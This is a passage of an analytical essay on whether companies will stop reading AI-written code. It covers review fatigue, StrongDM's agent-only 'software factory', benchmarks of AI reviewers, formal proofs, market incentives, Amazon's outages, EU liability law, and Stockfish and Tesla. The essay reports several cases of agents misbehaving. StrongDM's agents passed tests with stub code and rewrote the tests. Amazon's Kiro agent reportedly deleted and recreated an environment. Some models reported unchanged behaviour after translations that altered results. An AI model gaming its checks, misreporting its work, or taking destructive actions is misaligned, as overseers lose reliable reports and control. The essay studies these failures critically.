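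Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. An automated reviewer may already have pointed out small mistakes, and long changes may contain more repetitive code that needs no comment. Contributors can also use AI without leaving a trace, so some pull requests in the comparison group were probably AI-assisted. Bodkin and colleagues argue for audits, which gives them a reason to stress the decline, but they also say that fewer comments don't prove poor understanding.

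Most of these projects don't earn money from each change they merge. If their reviewers are also giving each change less attention, commercial pressure can't be the only cause. Commercial pressure may matter more for how an organisation responds. Volunteers can leave a pull request waiting until somebody has time, or refuse it, but a company with a target for merged pull requests has a reason to find a faster way to merge them.

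### What programmers say about skimming

Counting reviews can't explain why people read less carefully, so Agarwal and colleagues also collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads that mentioned code review, and randomly sampled 3,100 that were relevant and recent. A language model labelled the claims in each text, and the researchers used the labels to map by hand 67 cause-and-effect links that programmers suspect. The map shows what programmers argue about but not how common each problem is, and people who sell AI tools or have strong opinions about them probably write more than others.

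The explanation they found most often starts with the amount of code to review. One writer describes an engineer who has to review 200 AI-written pull requests in one planning period, and concludes that "they're skimming, not reading". Tiredness makes this worse. Some programmers say that reading AI-written code for a few hours tires them more than writing code for twice as long. They also say that reviewers who keep up for a few weeks may then start approving whatever they see.

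Many also blame the way AI-written code looks. It tends to be tidy and conventional, so reviewers take it for the work of a competent colleague and relax. For example, a hurried reader could mistake the refund function's many needless checks for care. Suspicious readers do better. One programmer treats AI-written code as the work of a confident junior colleague of only moderate ability and reads every line as a puzzle. But reading this way takes longer, and it is hard to keep up when more changes are waiting.

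Programmers also find it tiring to review code when nobody recorded the reasons behind it, a problem Storey calls intent debt. Agarwal and colleagues think this problem makes reviews less effective even when the reviewer tries hard.

Teams can do something about these problems without slowing the agents down. Some programmers recommend requiring a person's approval only for changes that could do serious damage and leaving the rest to automatic checks, which gives people less to read. Others say reviews improve when a team refuses to accept "the AI did it" as an excuse, because the person who submitted the code then has to answer for it and has more reason to read it.

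Without such rules, skimming could add to a team's cognitive debt. People who only skim one change will need longer to understand the next, or will skim that one too. In the earlier calculation of when skipping legibility saves time, each later change took a fixed 2 extra hours. If programmers are right about cognitive debt, the extra time would grow with every change that nobody reads properly, and a decision that saved time at first could become a bad one without anybody reconsidering it.

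## Whether tests, proofs and AI reviewers can replace reading

Engineers read a code change to find out whether it does what customers need, whether it does anything it shouldn't, and whether the team will be able to build on it next year. If tests, proofs or AI reviewers can check these things as well as people can, for less money, companies have no reason to pay people to read the code. These checks only have to do better than real reviewers, who often skim when they are tired.

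*The Art of Shipping Slopware*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this case from the experience of a programmer whose company already works this way. The essay argues that people's time costs orders of magnitude more than a model's, and that models are far better than people at reading and reviewing code. It concludes that a senior engineer wastes money by rejecting AI-written code as ugly and telling a junior to rewrite it by hand. In its view, code needs to be legible to agents, so wordy code is fine as long as everything a model needs is close together. The essay still says that every part of a product should have an owner who must clean it up, and it warns that programmers with agents build too many features.

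Some readers doubted that models can maintain what they write. One said that models duplicate code and then miss some of the copies when they change it. Another thought that models can probably maintain code that people can maintain, but that the reverse might not be true. A team that stopped keeping its code readable could end up with code that neither people nor models can maintain, and might take a year to find out. A third replied that models can cheaply rewrite bad code. But the team would still need to check that the rewritten program did the same job.

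### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls who can get into a company's systems. In July 2025 it set up a three-person team that would neither write nor review code. People write specifications and scenarios, and agents write code until the scenarios pass (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*).

The agents achieved little until the team added tests, and then the agents began passing the tests without writing code that worked. A function containing only `return true` passes any test that expects "true". In an access-control product, such a function could let everyone in. The agents could also rewrite tests stored in the same codebase as their code.

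The team therefore switched to scenarios, which describe what a user does from start to finish. It often stores them outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the examples researchers keep out of a model's training so they can test it on something new.

Running scenarios against real services such as Slack would hit usage limits, so StrongDM's AI team had agents build working imitations of six services. Willison (2026), who visited the team in October 2025, explains in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. The team also required the imitations to work with existing programs that connect to the real services. The team can now run thousands of scenarios an hour.

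A language model helps to judge the results, which the team summarises as a single number:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfy the user ÷ all runs observed

If 960 of 1,000 runs satisfy the user, satisfaction is 0.96. The score is the same whether every user has a problem one time in 25 or one kind of user has a problem every time. The difference matters in a security product, because an attacker will look for the route that fails.

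StrongDM's *Techniques* compares the company's code to a trained model's weights, which people judge only by the model's behavior. But people judge weights by behavior because they can't read them, while StrongDM has chosen not to read its code.

McCarthy reports neither a satisfaction score nor the number of faults that customers found, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works. He suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer, or $20,000 a month by Willison's estimate. A company could probably hire another engineer to read code for that money.

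### Who answers for unread code

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* asks who would be liable if an error in unread code let an intruder in: the engineers who designed the process, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product. Telling customers how the software was made would not help them much, because no standard defines what satisfaction score is good enough and no audit method covers software tested against imitations. Sellers still use the same "as is" disclaimers as when people wrote and reviewed the code.

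The page also claims that no person wrote the tests. This is overstated, because the page describes the engineers as curating the scenarios. A customer could at least ask those engineers what they decided to check.

The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM a month after StrongDM published its method (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Two weeks later, Delinea and Yubico presented a product that requires a person to approve risky steps, such as releasing agents' work to customers, with a physical security key (Yubico, 2026). The product is for other companies, so it doesn't show that StrongDM changed its own process. It also doesn't require the person with the key to read any code.

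*How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026), published in May by a member of the StrongDM team, is more cautious than the original rules. The author prefers to let routine changes through automatically and have a person check the risky ones. Each change should come with the agent's plan, a run showing the fault, the changed lines, a run showing the repair, and a note on remaining doubts. The author also admits that a check may test the wrong thing, that agents may learn to satisfy the checks instead of the user, and that an imitation of a service may stop matching the real one. The post gives no defect figures either.

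### Why nobody reads machine code

Programmers once wrote the processor's instructions more or less directly. Now a compiler translates their source code into those instructions, and hardly anyone reads the result. Mechanical Orchard's *Maintainable for whom?* considers whether people could also leave AI-written code unread if it passed thorough tests. The comparison depends on three properties of compilers.

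Compilers are deterministic, meaning that the same source and settings give the same output, but a coding agent might write the clear refund function one day and the version full of checks the next. This variation only matters if the team generates the code again, because the refund function, once written, calculates the same refund every time. Consistency also wouldn't guarantee correct code, since an agent could always make the same mistake.

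The second property is that compilers translate from a language with defined meanings, so a translation is either correct or incorrect. An instruction like "Refund the tax on returned goods" doesn't settle whether food and clothes have different rates, or what happens to discounts. The agent has to decide, and its decision may appear only in the code, so people who don't read the code may never learn that a decision was made. A more detailed specification would help, but one that settled every question would be nearly as long and exact as a program.

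Models can mistranslate code even when both languages have defined meanings. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested models that converted programs from Python 2 to Python 3. Dividing 7 by 2 gives 3 in the old version and 3.5 in the new one, so copying the division sign unchanged can alter the result without causing an error. When reviewing their own conversions, some models explained this difference correctly but still reported that the program behaved the same.

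Compilers also have many users who test them in practice. Many organisations may run into the same fault in a popular compiler, and one repair helps them all. Coding agents have many users too, but nobody else runs this shop's refund code. The agent's success with other companies' code is some evidence that it can do the job, but not that it wrote this refund code correctly.

Mechanical Orchard points out that most software engineering already relies on tests that give confidence without certainty. But it accepts that when software fails in use, people still have to work out why. When a compiled program fails, a programmer can go back to the source code, but if people can't read an AI agent's code, they have only the original request, which may not explain the fault.

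### What tests leave out

No test caught that the refund function uses a single tax rate, because none included a return with both food and clothes. More tests would help only if they included such a case.

If a team tests a random sample of *n* real uses and they all pass, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a program that failed at that rate would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. With 3,000 passes, the limit is one failure in a thousand. But StrongDM's scenarios are not a random sample of what customers do. If every simulated return contained only clothes, even three million runs would not reveal the mistake with food.

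Hiding the scenarios from the agents makes it harder for them to cheat, but this protection can weaken with repeated attempts. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents keep working until the hidden scenarios pass. If they learn from each failure, the code may gradually come to fit those scenarios without improving as much in other cases. Researchers have the same problem when they reuse a holdout set too often.

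Tests are more convincing when an older program already shows what the right behaviour is, as in the Bun rewrite. For a new feature, somebody has to work out the right behaviour first.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer can find problems that nobody wrote a test for. The most favourable recent evidence comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft. They collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half people found it afterwards. The AI reviewers were given these changes without being told that they contained bugs.

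Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs with its five most important comments, at a cost of about $3 per review. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after merging the code.

Out of every 100 bugs in this benchmark, people caught 50 before merging, Opus 5 caught 72, and together they caught 82. Removing the human reviewers would let 10 more bugs through, while removing Opus 5 would let 32 more through. The human figure is 50 only because the researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and bugs they had missed, and the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has found. Still, a team that uses only human reviewers should probably add an AI one.

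Opus 5 did better on these public projects than it would on many companies' code. When Yang and colleagues tested four leading models on 800 changes from two large private codebases, performance fell by up to 25.5%. In the private codebases, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects, but this explained only a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest may be because the models had seen the public projects in training.

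AI reviewers can also trust a description of the code over the code itself. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described what it was supposed to do. The reviewers opened the file with the bug in 96% of all runs but identified the bug in only 56%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in only 8% of their steps. Yang and colleagues conclude that only narrow changes with minor consequences are ready to go without human review.

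Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report much lower results in *CR-Bench-v2*, where the best systems found about a third of the known defects. But they tested older or smaller models, including GPT-5.2, and used only defects that the original review had missed. Opus 4.6 also found only 36% of such bugs in the Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft study, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to.

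Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the defects in Pereira and colleagues' test, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judges an AI reviewer by how useful its comments are could therefore badly overestimate how many bugs it catches. Anthropic reports that its engineers rarely reject its AI reviewer's findings, but that figure also leaves out the bugs the reviewer missed.

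### Whether the reviewer repeats the author's mistakes

Neither study shows how well AI reviewers check AI-written code. The Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft changes date back as far as 2015, so people must have written many of them. If a model wrote the code, a similar model might overlook the same mistakes.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of bugs. Together they will miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3) if their mistakes are independent, but still 30% if they always miss the same bugs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from the same family are closer to always missing the same bugs, because they share training data and rewards. Also, without a separate specification, the reviewer can only check whether the code makes sense by itself, so a function that consistently applies the wrong tax rule could look fine.

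Measurements suggest that a second AI review repeats much of the first but also raises new problems. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that 52.2% of the problems raised by either of two reviews from the same model appeared in both. Using different models may not help much more than repeating the same one. Yang and colleagues found slightly more bugs by combining three reviews from one model than by combining reviews from three different models.

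Models vary widely in how well they check their own work. In the Python conversions, they caught about 68% of the changes in meaning they had introduced. One model approved all of its own mistakes, while the model that made the most mistakes caught all of them. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 benefited from reviewing its own drafts but Claude Opus 4.7 did not, perhaps because Claude had already checked its work more thoroughly. A second pass sometimes broke correct code.

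A simple precaution is to start the review in a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites an experiment in which 14 older models often failed to correct mistakes in their own output but could correct the same mistakes when they appeared to come from someone else.

### What a proof proves

A formal proof can cover every possible input, which tests can't do for most programs. An engineer states mathematically what the program must do, and a checker such as Lean's confirms a proof that it always does so. For the refund function, the statement might be:

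*R* = round(*t* × Σ*pᵢ*)

Here *R* is the refund, *t* is the tax rate, and Σ*pᵢ* is the sum of the prices of all returned items that were taxed when sold. Ignoring the limits of computer arithmetic, the clear version and the one-liner always satisfy this statement, but the version full of checks does not, because it skips discounts recorded as negative prices. Trying to prove that version correct would expose this fault, which all three tests missed.

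But the proof would also approve the mistake about the single tax rate, because the statement contains the same mistake. The correct statement gives each item its own rate:

*R* = round(Σ*tᵢpᵢ*)

Someone has to read the statement and know that the shop charges 5% on food. That is much less work than reading a whole program, which is the best reason to think proofs could reduce the need for reading. The statement also has to be complete. If it requires only that a refund never exceed the tax paid, a function that always refunds nothing will satisfy it, much as `return true` satisfied StrongDM's tests.

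Cost used to be a major obstacle, but it may fall sharply now that AI systems can write very long proofs. A proof about the refund function would still depend on the shop's database correctly recording which goods were taxed.

### Finding faults after release

Monitoring a program in use can reveal cases nobody thought to specify. In the project histories Yang and colleagues searched, people found about as many of the bugs after merging the code as before.

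Teams can limit the damage by giving a new version to a few customers first. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 returns a day, one in 50 includes both food and clothes, and 1% of customers get the new refund code. The trial would cover 10 returns a day, and a mixed return would turn up only about once every five days. On a mixed return with $20 of food, the shop would refund a dollar too much. Nothing would crash, and few customers would complain. An automatic alarm would catch the error only if someone had already programmed the correct tax rates into it. A reader who knows the rates could spot the problem in the clear version within a minute.

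Monitoring is even less adequate when a single failure can do serious harm. If StrongDM's software gave the wrong person access, the record might look like an ordinary login, and that person could copy confidential files before anyone noticed.

### What people notice when they read

People are also better at noticing problems that will make code hard to work with later. In Yang and colleagues' study, human reviewers did relatively well compared with AI reviewers on bugs that affected maintainability, but relatively badly on severe ones. The study's benchmark excludes comments about style, naming and reorganising code, so it leaves out much of what people do to keep code legible.

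*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that more than 95% of AI reviewers' comments were about defects in the code or ways to improve it. Human reviewers also asked questions to understand the change, discussed how to test it and shared knowledge with colleagues. An AI reviewer could ask similar questions, but if only another agent answered them, nobody on the team would learn anything. Stanford Law School has raised the concern that people who stop reading code will eventually lose the skill they need when something fails.

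Projects adopted 56.5% of the human reviewers' suggestions for changing code and 16.6% of the AI reviewers' suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions came with larger increases in code size and complexity than the adopted human ones. A team that leaves review to agents may therefore catch more bugs now but have more trouble reading the code later.

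## Whether the market rewards readable code in the end

If hard-to-read code costs a company money, and the company notices, it will pay for clearer code without outside pressure. The third premise, that the costs come late or fall on other people, implies that this rarely happens.

### The case that simple code will win

Choi (2026), in *Slop Is Not Necessarily The Future*, expects economic incentives to push AI models towards writing good code. He works at Greptile, which sells AI code review. He uses the software designer John Ousterhout's definition of good code as simple and easy to understand and change. An agent can read less of such code to find what to change, and write fewer lines to change it. Since business customers usually pay by the token, Choi concludes that simple code is cheaper to write and maintain. He expects competition to favour the models that help programmers ship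 reliable features fastest, which he thinks requires maintainable code.

Choi doesn't claim that this is happening yet. By Greptile's count, lines of code per developer rose 3.5-fold between June 2025 and June 2026, and the median pull request grew from 68 changed lines to 122. He thinks the industry is still focused on getting AI to work at all. He also acknowledges that most users get what they asked for, and that AI developers earn money from every token.

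The evidence so far doesn't show that clean code is cheaper to write. When Orlanski and colleagues asked OpenAI's models for cleaner code, each stage cost 11% to 25% more. Any savings would therefore have to come later, when someone changes the code. Some programmers already work on that assumption. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes one who stopped to reorganise part of a program to give himself and the AI a better structure to work with. Another said his code was better organised than it would otherwise have been because refactoring had become so easy.

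Wanting clean code also doesn't guarantee getting it, since most of the programs in Orlanski and colleagues' experiment kept deteriorating anyway. Competition can reward a model that avoids this only if some developer knows how to train one.

### What buyers can see

A shop's customers see its prices and whether their refunds arrive, but they never see its source code. A rival shop with messier code and one more feature will look better to them until something breaks.

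A software shop that buys access to an AI model can read all the code the model writes, so it could compare two models and choose the one whose code its engineers find easier to follow. But if the engineers have stopped reading the code, they will notice only that work has become slower. By then the shop may have switched models twice, and it will be hard to tell which one caused the slowdown.

Some of the costs of unreadable code fall on the company that owns it. The Swedish company CodeScene sells a score called CodeHealth, which rates files from 1 to 10 and drops when a file contains problems such as deeply nested conditions, overly complex functions or duplicated logic. In an earlier study of 39 companies' codebases, cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026), files with low scores took considerably longer to work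 on and contained more defects. However, fewer than 10% of organisations track technical debt methodically, according to research cited in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026), so the rest may be losing money to it without knowing how much.

Amazon's engineering leaders describe the same difficulty in a memo to the company's programmers, which Terkowitz (2026) published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo says it is best to judge engineers by long-term results, but that these can be "time delayed, difficult to measure, and hard to isolate from other trends". So some teams have counted tokens, use of AI tools or code changes instead. The memo calls these measures deeply flawed and warns that making lines of code a target could increase complexity, but it also says the measures currently correlate well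 with the results that matter. The memo supports the part of the third premise about what the numbers leave out, even though the company itself bears many of the costs.

### Whether agents work better in clean code

If agents need the same kind of code as people, companies could end up with readable code just by trying to use fewer tokens and make fewer mistakes. Borg and colleagues tested part of this idea. They took 5,000 correct Python solutions to programming-contest problems, half of which had a CodeHealth score of at least 9, which CodeScene calls healthy. Five small or mid-sized models refactored all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refactored 1,000, both directly and through Claude Code. The researchers then ran each problem's tests on the refactored code. This table shows how often refactoring broke the program.

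| Model | Healthy code | Unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| GLM-4-32B | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% |

All five smaller models did significantly better on healthy code. The differences for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code were not statistically significant, but bad code may still affect strong models. With only 1,000 programs, Sonnet's result is compatible with anything from 39% fewer failures on healthy code to 12% more, a range that includes the effects found for the smaller models.

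Still, there is less to gain from clean code when a model rarely fails. Healthy code prevented about 9 failures per 100 attempts for Qwen, but only 1 or 2 for Claude Code. If that pattern continues, companies will have less reason to pay for clean code as models improve. But Claude Code's low failure rate partly reflects easier work, because it took fewer risks than the other models and often just renamed variables and tidied the formatting.

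Contest solutions are short, self-contained programs that nobody expects to maintain. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues used more realistic material, 465 pull requests that agents had written for 246 open-source projects. Four AI agents reviewed each pull request, and a fifth agent fixed the problems they found. The researchers repeated this with three models and counted the tokens.

Reviewing agents used 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens for each extra point of CodeHealth, depending on the model. A typical unhealthy pull request scored 2.8 and a typical healthy one 9.7, which compounds to roughly 22% to 35% fewer tokens for the healthy one. The agents took more steps in unhealthy code but didn't write more comments about it.

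At those rates, clean code could soon pay for itself. Suppose, with invented prices, that an agent spends $10 on tokens to write a feature and another $2.50 to write it cleanly. If each later review costs $4 and clean code saves 22% of that, the company saves 88 cents per review and recovers the extra cost by the third. But five minutes of an engineer's time spent considering this costs more than $2.50, so the incentive would matter mainly to companies that run agents on a very large scale.

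It is also unclear whether the agents used fewer tokens because the code was healthier. When the researchers accounted for file length, the link between CodeHealth and token use disappeared. They think unhealthy code uses more tokens largely because it sits in longer files. If so, a company could save many of the same tokens by splitting up long files, whether or not the code became easier for a person to understand.

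The two studies also didn't test whether agents benefit from descriptive names or from a record of why the code works as it does, both of which people rely on. Borg and colleagues removed all comments before the test, and renaming variables rarely changes a CodeHealth score. The one-line refund function from earlier uses few tokens and has no nested conditions, so an agent might handle it easily while a new engineer struggled to understand the multiplication.

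CodeScene employs some of the researchers behind both studies and sells the score they tested. The results still give reasonable support to a limited version of Choi's argument. Small files and simple structure seem to help both people and agents, so cost pressure may preserve them. There is much less reason to expect it to preserve clear names, useful comments or recorded reasons.

### More code but few more products

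In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether the extra code written with AI turns into software that people use. They combined GitHub activity data for more than 100,000 programmers with records of their AI use, and compared programmers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not.

Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%. With interactive agents the cumulative increase was 140%, and with autonomous agents it was 180%. But according to MIT Sloan, programmers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, with no matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

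The researchers attribute this to the work that people still have to do, where AI can't easily replace them. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, extra AI is useless without extra human effort, and at high values either can replace the other.

A standard formula from economics shows what 0.25 implies. If AI and human effort have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, then

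output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the amount of AI work and *H* the amount of human work, both starting at 1. If *A* rises by 180% and *H* stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%. But if human work also rises by 10%, output goes up by 36%.

In this example, speeding up the human part of the work helps most. Readable code could do that, because engineers who understand a change quickly can also approve or correct it quickly. But a manager could also get more releases by removing the human step altogether. Demirer and colleagues' results are consistent with either decision, at least until something goes wrong.

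The results also don't show that review is the main obstacle. People still have to decide what to build and persuade someone to use it. Downloads may have stayed flat because users have only so much time for apps. Downloads also don't measure the value of a bank's internal software or of improvements to existing products. The study doesn't compare readable code with unreadable code.

But it does suggest that a company can easily overestimate how much it gains from writing code faster. If 180% more commits lead to 30% more releases and no more users, much of the extra code earns no extra money. Commits are therefore a poor measure of the time saved in the break-even rule.

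### Amazon's outages and the 90-day reset

When a large online shop stops working, it loses money within minutes. Amazon had several such failures after encouraging its engineers to use AI, but the company and the press disagree about how much AI contributed to them.

The best-known outage, which affected Fortnite and Reddit in October 2025, was not one of these cases. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* points out that it came from an error in the system that connects web addresses to computers. The dispute concerns a smaller failure that December at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. The Standard relays a Financial Times report that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption reportedly lasted 13 hours.

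Amazon blames a person who had set up access permissions incorrectly. It says the failure affected one tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS. The two accounts of the first incident are compatible, because an agent can delete a system only if someone has given it permission to. Afterwards, Amazon required a second person to review access to live systems. More readable code from the agent would probably not have helped, since the problem was what the agent was allowed to do.

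On 2 March 2026, Amazon customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which reportedly lost Amazon 120,000 orders. An outage on 5 March lost it another 6.3 million, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. For six hours, shoppers couldn't check out or see their account details and product prices. PC Gamer, citing CNBC, traces that outage to a software code deployment, but that doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

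*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the Financial Times' account of a document prepared for a meeting about the failures. An early version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has an obvious interest in this version, but outsiders can't check either account without the incident records.

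Amazon then introduced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. According to Canadian Occupational Safety, engineers changing these systems had to get extra approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, called this "controlled friction".

Accounts also differ on whether the rules singled out AI. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports, again citing the Financial Times, that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon says it introduced no new approval rules for engineers who use AI. Both the reset and Amazon's denial make sense if the stricter rules covered every change to the critical systems, whether a person or AI wrote it.

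The case is evidence that careless changes can do harm quickly. Amazon lost orders within hours and, within days, slowed down its engineers by requiring extra approvals. But the harm came from failures, and there is no public evidence that illegible code caused those failures. A company can also require extra approvals without making its code any more legible, because reviewers can approve changes without reading them carefully.

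The reset also applied only where failures are expensive and easy to see. Elsewhere, Amazon has continued to reduce people's role in writing code. At a 2026 conference, the AWS engineer Clare Liguori described teams in which people write perhaps 1% or 2% of the code and rarely intervene (AI Engineer, 2026). The reported median productivity gain in Amazon's pilot projects was 4.5 times. Keeping strict checks on payments while relaxing them for less critical software may be sensible, but it means that the market protects readable code for some software more than for other software.

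### What the law requires

Amazon itself bore much of the cost of its outages. When bad software harms other people, the law can make the responsible company pay, which would also weaken the third premise.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. If defective software in an insulin pump gives someone the wrong dose, that person can claim compensation without proving the manufacturer was careless. The directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a shopper who received too small a tax refund.

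A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, and the court can require that evidence in an understandable form. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The company can challenge both presumptions.

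None of this requires readable code, though a company whose engineers can't explain their own program will struggle to show that it didn't cause the harm. But having read the code carefully is no defence if the product was defective. The directive therefore gives companies a reason to prevent harm and lets them decide whether reading, testing or something else does this most cheaply.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, but generally not an ordinary shop's website. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, list the main outside components in their software, test security regularly and fix flaws throughout a support period that normally lasts at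 least five years.

Manufacturers must also document how the parts of the software fit together, which preserves some of the understanding that teams lose through cognitive debt. But the act doesn't require code that a person can follow. A manufacturer could have agents find and fix the flaws, as long as the product meets the security requirements and the documentation is accurate. Readable code would be most useful if the agents failed and a serious flaw had to be fixed quickly.

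The rules for aircraft software come closest to legally requiring legible code. Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a standard published in 2011, as a way to show that software is safe enough to certify. For the most critical software, engineers must be able to trace each part of the source code to a written requirement, and each requirement to the code that fulfils it. They must also check that the code follows the project's coding rules, which usually limit complexity, and someone other than the author must do some of the checking.

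Under these rules, an engineer reviewing the refund function full of needless checks would have to find a requirement to refund nothing when the tax rate is missing, justify the check, or remove it. This would preserve the reasons for the code as well as the code itself. But the standard allows engineers to skip some of the usual source code review if the program that generated the code has passed a demanding qualification process. A language model would have difficulty qualifying because its output varies.

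## Whether source code itself could be given up

The aircraft rules assume that there is source code to check. The strongest version of the claim is that organisations will eventually give up source code entirely, because systems nobody can read will perform better. This has already happened in parts of two well-known systems, a chess program and a driving system for cars. In both, a neural network (a trained table of numbers, like the ones inside language models) replaced some of the hand-written code.

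### Stockfish deletes its chess knowledge

Stockfish is a free chess program developed by volunteers and is stronger than any human player. Its search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and its evaluation scores each resulting position. Until 2020 the evaluation was ordinary code, in which experts had written down chess concepts, such as king safety, and tuned how much each one counted.

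In August 2020 the project added an evaluation by a neural network, which had learned from millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network gained about 93 points on the Elo scale, the rating system chess players use, in a test of 60,000 games. A rating lead of *D* points translates into results as follows:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A lead of 93 Elo points means scoring about 63% of the available points, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. The version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the whole new release was about 130 Elo points above the previous one.

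The developers kept the old evaluation for almost three more years, hoping it would provide ideas for improving the network or the search, but it didn't. By 2023 it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, so it would be expected to score only 19% in a match between them. The playing strength lost by using the readable evaluation had therefore grown considerably since 2020.

The hand-written evaluation made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code when the project deleted it in mid-2023. According to the developers' explanation, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the old code was still useful when one side was so far ahead that a quick, rough judgement was good enough. Three tests of 100,000 games each showed that Stockfish lost about 2 Elo points without it. The developers accepted the loss because they no longer wanted to maintain so much code for so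 little benefit. In the next release, according to the Stockfish team, a second, smaller network took over the quick judgements, and the program gained up to 27 points overall.

Stockfish shows that developers can give up readable code in pursuit of a target number even when nobody is trying to earn money. That supports the first two premises, but it also means commercial pressure isn't needed to explain the result. Some users lost something they valued. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one complained that the network is a black box, while the old evaluation had about a dozen factors that matched how people think about chess and could be switched on or off. The user thought the decision showed that the community cared only about playing strength.

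The search is still ordinary code, and people still choose some of the network's inputs. According to the Stockfish release notes, the developers gave version 18 information about which pieces are under threat, and version 19 information about pairs of pawns. But nobody writes down how much a threatened piece should count.

This trade is also unusually easy to make in chess, because anyone can compare two versions over 100,000 games, the rules determine who won, and a bad move hurts nobody.

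### Tesla replaces its driving rules

Tesla had more money at stake, since it sells its driving system, Full Self-Driving, to car owners. It released version 12 in early 2024. The release notes, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* (2024), describe "a single end-to-end neural network trained on millions of video clips" that replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. "End-to-end" means the network turns camera images into driving commands without hand-written rules in between. Highway driving followed at the end of September 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

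At a demonstration reported by InsideEVs, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said, "There is no line of code that says there is a roundabout." On the same drive, the car slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said the company's data showed that only 0.5% of human drivers stop completely.

To correct this in hand-written code, an engineer could look for the rule about stop signs. With a network, the engineer has to change the training, then test whether the car behaves differently and whether anything else has changed.

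Elluswamy gave Tesla's reasons in a post on 25 October 2025, which Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) describes. Many companies split self-driving into separate parts for seeing, predicting and planning. He accepts that this may be easier to debug at first, but argues that training everything together improves the whole system. Some decisions are also hard to write as rules, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly use an empty oncoming lane. According to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla has built tools that reconstruct scenes in three dimensions and simulate new ones. These tools help engineers test the network, but don't show its decisions as readable rules.

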